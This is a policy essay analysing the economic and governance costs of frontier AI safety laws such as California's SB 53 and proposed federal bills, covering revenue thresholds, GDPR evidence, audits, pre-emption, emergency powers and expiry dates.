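French companies respond to size thresholds in regulation. Many French labor laws, including the duty to set up a works council, begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and unusually few above. From this pattern they estimated that the laws cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. They put the loss to society at 3.4% of GDP under their main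 assumptions, which include wages that adjust only partly, and at 1.3% if wages could adjust fully.

A company near SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold has much less reason to limit its growth. If the stricter tier cost $750,000 a year and the company kept 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it would need $3.75 million in extra revenue to cover the cost. It would therefore gain by stopping at $500 million only if it otherwise expected revenue below $503.75 million. Even if delays and lost flexibility made the tier ten times as expensive, that figure would rise only to $537.5 million. The company also could not avoid the tier by creating a smaller subsidiary, because the act adds together the revenues of a developer and its affiliates.

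Developers are more likely to cluster just below the compute threshold. A developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations would avoid the whole act, and using 1% less computing would hardly affect the model. Under the present rules this would save little money, since a large company already writes most of the required documents. The incentive would be much stronger if a legislature required an expensive evaluation at the same threshold.

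### What happened after the GDPR

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Unlike SB 53, it applies to companies of almost any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU.

App makers seem to have reacted strongly to the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps left the store after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how apps enter the market and attract users, they estimated that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. The fall in new apps is the more worrying result, because some of the apps that left may have had few users. But comparing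 one store before and after the law can't fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes at the time.

There is also evidence that large suppliers gained market share. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring visits. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the change among advertising suppliers lasted.

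*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies around the world by their exposure to the GDPR, and estimated that the regulation reduced exposed companies' profits by 8% and sales by 2%. Profits fell almost twice as much as the average at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

These studies are a good reason not to apply a fixed duty to every AI company. They are weak evidence about the effects of SB 53, which exempts almost all AI companies and doesn't restrict the data a company can use to earn money. The study of website suppliers is the most relevant, because many small suppliers lost business when their customers became cautious. Exempt AI start-ups could lose business in the same way if large customers decided that buying from a well-known developer was legally safer.

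### Do large developers benefit?

Investors and start-ups were among the main opponents of SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds young companies, campaigned against it. They worried most that potential liability would discourage companies from publishing models that start-ups could build on. Winter and Bullock think lawmakers probably added the $100 million training-cost condition to assure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. The condition did not settle the argument, because start-ups depend on models that large businesses publish.

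SB 53 removed most of the provisions behind the objection about costs for smaller developers, but some critics continued to make it. In a letter printed by the California Senate Rules Committee, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told lawmakers that the bill's safety protocols would place a "heavy administrative burden" on start-ups and smaller companies. The final act doesn't require start-ups with revenue below $500 million to write these protocols. It also doesn't include the $100 million computing-cost threshold that the association criticized.

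Some critics accuse large developers of supporting regulation because it hinders their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, of using fear to capture regulators. He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

Some laws can benefit a large developer by driving out smaller rivals. Suppose a rule costs every developer $1 million a year and drives out a small company that would have taken $20 million in annual sales, or 0.1%, from a company with $20 billion in revenue. At a profit margin of 20%, the larger company keeps $4 million in profit that it would have lost. It gains $3 million after paying for compliance, while the public has one fewer developer to choose from.

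Regulation can give a large developer an advantage over a smaller rival only if the rival also has to pay to comply. If the law exempts the rival, the large developer alone bears the direct cost, so SB 53's stricter tier is a poor way to disadvantage smaller companies. A licensing law without an exemption would be much more effective. Large developers might still benefit from indirect costs to smaller rivals, or from helping to write rules that match what they already do.

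The large companies' behavior does not fit a simple version of the accusation that they support regulation to protect themselves from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, refused to support SB 53 without further amendments. OpenAI has since asked California to add a monitoring duty, which it could afford more easily than a new rival could, but it made the request only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so it had other reasons. A legislature can judge such proposals without settling a company's motives, by checking whether the duty would reach smaller developers and what it would cost them.

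### Small companies with dangerous models

The reason to exempt companies with low revenue is that they are less dangerous or less able to pay, but either may not be true. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $2 billion in 2025 without a product to sell. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 operations, it could easily afford a safety framework, but SB 53 would not require one. New York's earlier definition, based on computing instead of revenue, might have covered it.

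California's legislature acknowledged in the act's findings, as published by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". That plan relies on someone noticing the danger first, but smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under the act if they fail to report an incident.

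Whether an exemption for small developers is worthwhile depends on how dangerous their models are. Suppose it saves five small frontier developers $750,000 each, or $3.75 million a year. If their models are harmless, society keeps the saving. If one of them could cause a $10 billion disaster, the exemption is a mistake if the waived duties would have cut the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 0.0375 percentage points. An exemption therefore makes a law cheaper if the danger is negligible but weaker if it is serious, a trade-off that low-regret measures were supposed to keep small.

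A government could avoid much of the trade-off by paying for small developers' compliance. In this example, covering the full cost would take $3.75 million a year, less than twice what California's Department of Justice expected to spend on its own staff. Developers could then write frameworks and assess their models without using money they need for research. A subsidy would not prevent unfinished reports from delaying releases, and taxpayers would lose the $3.75 million if the danger turned out to be negligible. The subsidy is best suited to companies that can train frontier models but have little money to spare. A well-funded company without revenue can pay its own compliance costs, so eligibility would have to depend on spending as well as sales.

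## False reassurance, displaced laws and government misuse

The estimates so far cover what companies and agencies spend. A disclosure law can also cause harm through what governments do, or stop doing, after it passes.

### Does a light law delay a stronger one?

Voters who hear that their state has passed an AI safety law may stop asking for another, even if the law only makes companies publish documents. In the earlier worked example, if the danger is serious, society loses 100 with no rule, 70 with the disclosure package and 20 with licensing. Those figures rest on the assumption that a legislature that passes nothing now will never pass anything.

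Suppose instead that public pressure has a 30% chance of producing a licensing law in time. The average loss without the package is then 76. A package that satisfied the public and ended the pressure would save only 6 units, not 30. If the chance of licensing were above 37.5%, such a package would increase the average loss. If the danger is negligible, however, delaying the licensing law is a benefit, because society doesn't need it.

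So far there is little sign that disclosure laws have ended the demand for stronger ones. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits, about eight months after Newsom signed SB 53. California itself published recommendations for further legislation in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

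It is harder to show that disclosure created the demand for audits, because lawmakers in California and New York wanted audits before they had disclosure laws, and settled for disclosure. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required audits, and so would an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Two California bills from early 2025 also predate SB 53: SB 813, on private bodies that would certify AI safety, and AB 1405, on registering AI auditors.

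Disclosure made one kind of audit easier to legislate. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which they can do only if the company has written one.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is more likely to give false reassurance than any of these laws. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police", with internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company could dismiss a critical auditor without legal penalty. It may still give companies and auditors some practice before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. California published its recommendations seven weeks after the signing, so the accord did not stop that state from considering further measures.

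In some places the alternative to a light law is no law. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House told lawmakers it was "categorically opposed". An advocate who had rejected the bill as too weak would have had no prospect of a licensing law instead.

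### Why audits are harder to call low-regret

Winter and Bullock concede that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as disclosure, but they expect the burden to be small if auditors keep companies' secrets safe. They also note that some leading developers have asked for audit requirements.

The burden of an audit depends on what the auditor has to decide. Under SB 315, the auditor compares a company's conduct with its framework. If each audit cost a hypothetical $2 million in fees and staff time, ten large developers would spend $20 million a year, compared with the $7.5 million assumed earlier for publication. If the danger turned out to be negligible, society would get very little benefit from that spending, although an auditor who examined a company's security might occasionally prevent a theft.

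In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required a more demanding kind of audit. Large developers would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The auditor would also have judged whether a company's safeguards were good enough, even if the company had followed its framework perfectly. On the invented figures, twice-yearly audits would cost $40 million.

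The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) set the standard for that judgment. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, its safeguards are acceptable only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.5%. An auditor who estimated that probability at 0.4% would approve them, while one who estimated 3% would not.

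Unlike disclosure rules, an audit of this kind requires someone to decide how likely each model is to cause a disaster. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a Trahan aide said the final bill would make companies do whatever the auditor considered necessary. Such an audit would resemble licensing, with a private firm making the decision.

It is also unclear how to make the auditors reliable. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December discussion in which Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, said Utah lawmakers were looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from established standards bodies.

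In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms could insure against a billion-dollar disaster, so some protection may be necessary to attract auditors. But this protection also removes a strong reason to be careful, and a careless approval could be worse than no audit if officials and customers relied on it.

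The bill has two partial remedies. The Commerce Department could revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough auditors and whether they were independent of the industry. A simple audit of compliance may still be low-regret if it is cheap. People who already think the danger is substantial can better defend an audit of whether the safeguards are adequate as a precaution than as a low-regret measure.

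### The price of a single federal law

The Great American AI Act draft offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Displacing state law in this way, called pre-emption, can do far more harm than the paperwork.

The draft's federal duties largely copied SB 53, but the draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly. A company would have had to report the theft of model weights, a loss of control or a failure of its safeguards even if nobody was hurt. Each violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million per day. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, $100 million a year.

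In return, for three years no state could have kept or enforced a law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws would have stayed in force. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. The clause might also have displaced other laws, since a rule about chatbots can require a company to change how it trains them.

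Safety advocates disagreed about whether to accept the exchange. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim called the draft the best and most serious AI safety bill yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, two advocacy groups that want stronger safeguards, opposed it. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, argued that the exchange was worth accepting because the federal government would start building the expertise it needs, while waiting for a better bill might waste years. Opponents replied that states would be unable to strengthen their frontier laws in the meantime, which would leave the task to Congress, and Congress had not yet passed a frontier law.

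Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the clause. In their letter, they predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court to attack other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which laws disappear. Suppose a federal disclosure rule costs $7.5 million a year and prevents $20 million in harm, a net gain of $12.5 million. If it displaces state audits that would cost $30 million and prevent $100 million in harm, society loses their net benefit of $70 million and ends up $57.5 million a year worse off. But if it displaces ten state laws that each cost $2 million and only repeat the federal rule, society saves another $20 million.

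A broad clause overriding state laws could do harm even if frontier AI poses no catastrophic danger. For example, children would lose protection if it cancelled a state law that kept chatbots from encouraging them to hurt themselves. A disclosure duty that would be no-regret by itself could therefore no longer qualify when packaged with such a clause.

Winter and Bullock would displace state rules only after Congress has decided what should replace them. For example, one bill could create federal transparency requirements and displace state ones. They opposed an earlier proposal to suspend most state AI laws for ten years because it offered nothing in their place. The Senate removed that proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. They also point out that a decision to displace state laws would be difficult to reverse, since Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

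The FRONTIER Act comes closer to Winter and Bullock's approach. It would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It explicitly preserves general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws protecting children. Whistleblower protection isn't among the three areas, so SB 53's protections would probably survive.

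The federal duties in the July bill are also stronger than California's in some respects. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would address the problem of companies promising too little. But developers with revenue below $50 million over three years would be exempt from the heavier duties however much they spend, including well-funded companies with nothing to sell.

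Two features of the pre-emption clause could cause trouble. The word "new" leaves unclear whether SB 53, which is already in force, would survive, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets. The clause, in its July version, also has no expiry date, so it would last until Congress repealed it. At the December panel, Fiefia criticized a three-year limit on state action, calling three years "a lifetime in AI", but that limit was in the June draft.

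As of December 2026, the bill has not passed and will lapse in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her November 19 summary proposes "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She has not released the full text. None of the three panelists in December expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

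A federal floor would remove most of the danger of losing a stronger state law, but courts would have to decide which laws are stronger. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but usually only if someone has been hurt. A federal rule might allow 15 days but also cover incidents without injuries, so a company could reasonably argue that either rule is more protective.

A floor would also leave in place some of the differences between states that companies wanted Congress to remove. CCIA's chief economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of those in 2025, so it is almost no help in estimating the savings from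 displacing a few frontier laws.

The federal government has also tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state can therefore lose protections under federal pressure without a federal rule to replace them.

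### Officials who misuse their powers

Some critics fear that a government able to regulate AI will regulate it too much. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program for testing frontier models before release. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies rather than models, called the order a mistake because he thought it prepared the way for licensing. If he is right, even a voluntary program could make the costly false alarms in the earlier calculation more likely.

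Under the heading "Giving the Government a Hammer", Winter and Bullock accept that regulators with new tools may look for reasons to use them, but think it short-sighted to keep regulators incompetent on purpose. An unprepared government that suddenly faced a real emergency might act more harshly and do it badly. Winter and Bullock would rely on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous agencies, and they argue that information gathering and whistleblower protection are not easily abused.

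The second half of that reply is stronger than the first. In a dispute that began in early 2026, the abuse seems to have come from within the executive branch. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. The department's response included trying to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes that response as retaliation. White House oversight would be little help if the White House supported the department.

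Winter and Bullock wrote in April that the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. They also saw a reason for such powers, since in a real emergency people might want the government to exclude a dangerous company from military supply chains or force it to change a model. By June, Transformer reported signs that the dispute was easing, including news that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

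The dispute is a poor argument against disclosure laws, since the department used powers it already had and learned about Anthropic's restrictions by negotiating with the company. Disclosure laws could still be abused, however. An attorney general who disliked a developer could search its safety framework for an ambiguous promise and sue over it, while ignoring the same fault in a friendlier company's framework.

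The case for caution is much stronger when a bill adds emergency powers to disclosure requirements, as the FRONTIER Act does. The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days without a technical assessment. During that time, the company could go to court only to argue that the power itself was unconstitutional. Willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

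Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, half of it from one model. Suspending that model for 45 days could cost the developer about $1.2 billion in revenue. An official might be able to win a contract dispute just by threatening to order the suspension.

The bill includes several protections against this:

- The company would normally get notice and a chance to correct the problem before a provisional order.
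- It could request a hearing, with a decision due within 30 days, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.
- The Secretary could not repeat an expired provisional order on the same facts.
- A final order would expire after 90 days, could be renewed only with a fresh finding, and could be challenged in federal court.

The bill would also bar any federal official, including the President, from using another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit some older, vaguer powers, but it would not have helped Anthropic, because an official can designate a company a supply-chain risk without claiming that its model is about to cause a catastrophe.

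Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their program because those powers could be abused. They suggest another safeguard: letting officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. This might stop some abuses that depend on an AI system's cooperation, but it would not stop an official from deciding to punish a developer.

Asterisk's essay assumes that a hostile government will sometimes be in charge. It borrows the engineering idea of "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps working when a part fails, as an airplane can land after losing an engine. Biden's executive order on AI did not degrade gracefully, because Trump rescinded it in his first week.

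The essay presents the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act as better designed, because employees' right to go to court after 180 days keeps officials from stalling a complaint indefinitely. A hostile Department of Labor could still rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline, but it would have to state its position publicly.

Published information is harder to suppress than confidential reports. If developers report only to a federal office, an administration can ignore every report, but anyone can read a published framework. Keeping state laws also lets states act when federal officials won't. Another drawback of pre-emption is that it would remove this backup, which matters most under a government that people have good reason to fear.

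The Asterisk essay also recommends that Congress revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which provided independent technical advice from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. It further proposes funding technical help for state attorneys general through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is an odd choice, since in July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws. The essay recommends a legal guarantee of neutral service, but that might not be enough.

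The essay acknowledges that spreading power across several bodies can slow a well-meaning government as well as a hostile one, and that some states will pass bad laws.

### Rules that outlive their purpose

A rule can also cause regret by lasting too long. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power, where they think excessive regulation has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution from other fuels. A duty to publish documents could not do nearly that much damage, but it could require companies to keep writing about a danger after vaccines or better software had removed it.

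An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but a useful rule may disappear because they are busy or divided. Suppose a reporting rule wastes $5 million a year if the danger is negligible and is worth $50 million a year if the danger is serious. If the danger is negligible, letting the rule expire saves $5 million a year. If the danger is serious and there is a 40% chance that Congress fails to renew the rule, the expiry date costs $20 million a year on average. The expiry date is therefore worth having only if the probability of serious danger is below 20%.

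Expiry dates are better suited to emergency orders and pre-emption. When an emergency order lapses, an official who still sees a danger can make a new finding, which takes much less effort than passing a law. When pre-emption lapses, states can again respond to whatever has happened since. The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on its emergency orders but not on pre-emption. If Congress gives the federal duties an expiry date, it should make the pre-emption clause expire at the same time. Otherwise the duties could disappear while states remained unable to replace them.

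Scheduled reviews avoid the sudden loss of a useful rule, but officials can ignore their conclusions. The June draft, much like California's law, would have required yearly recommendations on its definitions from 2028, without requiring anyone to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the Commerce Department to review its requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and allowing it to update them itself. The department could also raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, though Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them.

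Some rules need a review that can change the law's basic categories. Winter and Bullock note that regulators can update much of the EU AI Act, but not its focus on models rather than companies. That focus often makes it unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties, and a yearly review of the numbers wouldn't solve the problem.

Legislators can also limit an agency's powers from the start. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models, but giving it no power to approve or block their release. A limit like this would reassure sceptics that testing won't quietly become licensing. It would also leave the center unable to act on an alarming result, so someone else would need the power to do so in an emergency.

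A narrow mandate works badly if it limits what officials are allowed to learn, as SB 53's definition of an incident did after the Hugging Face attack. A legislature worried about overreach would do better to require reports of a wider range of incidents and restrict how officials can use the reports, for example by barring their use in decisions about government contracts.
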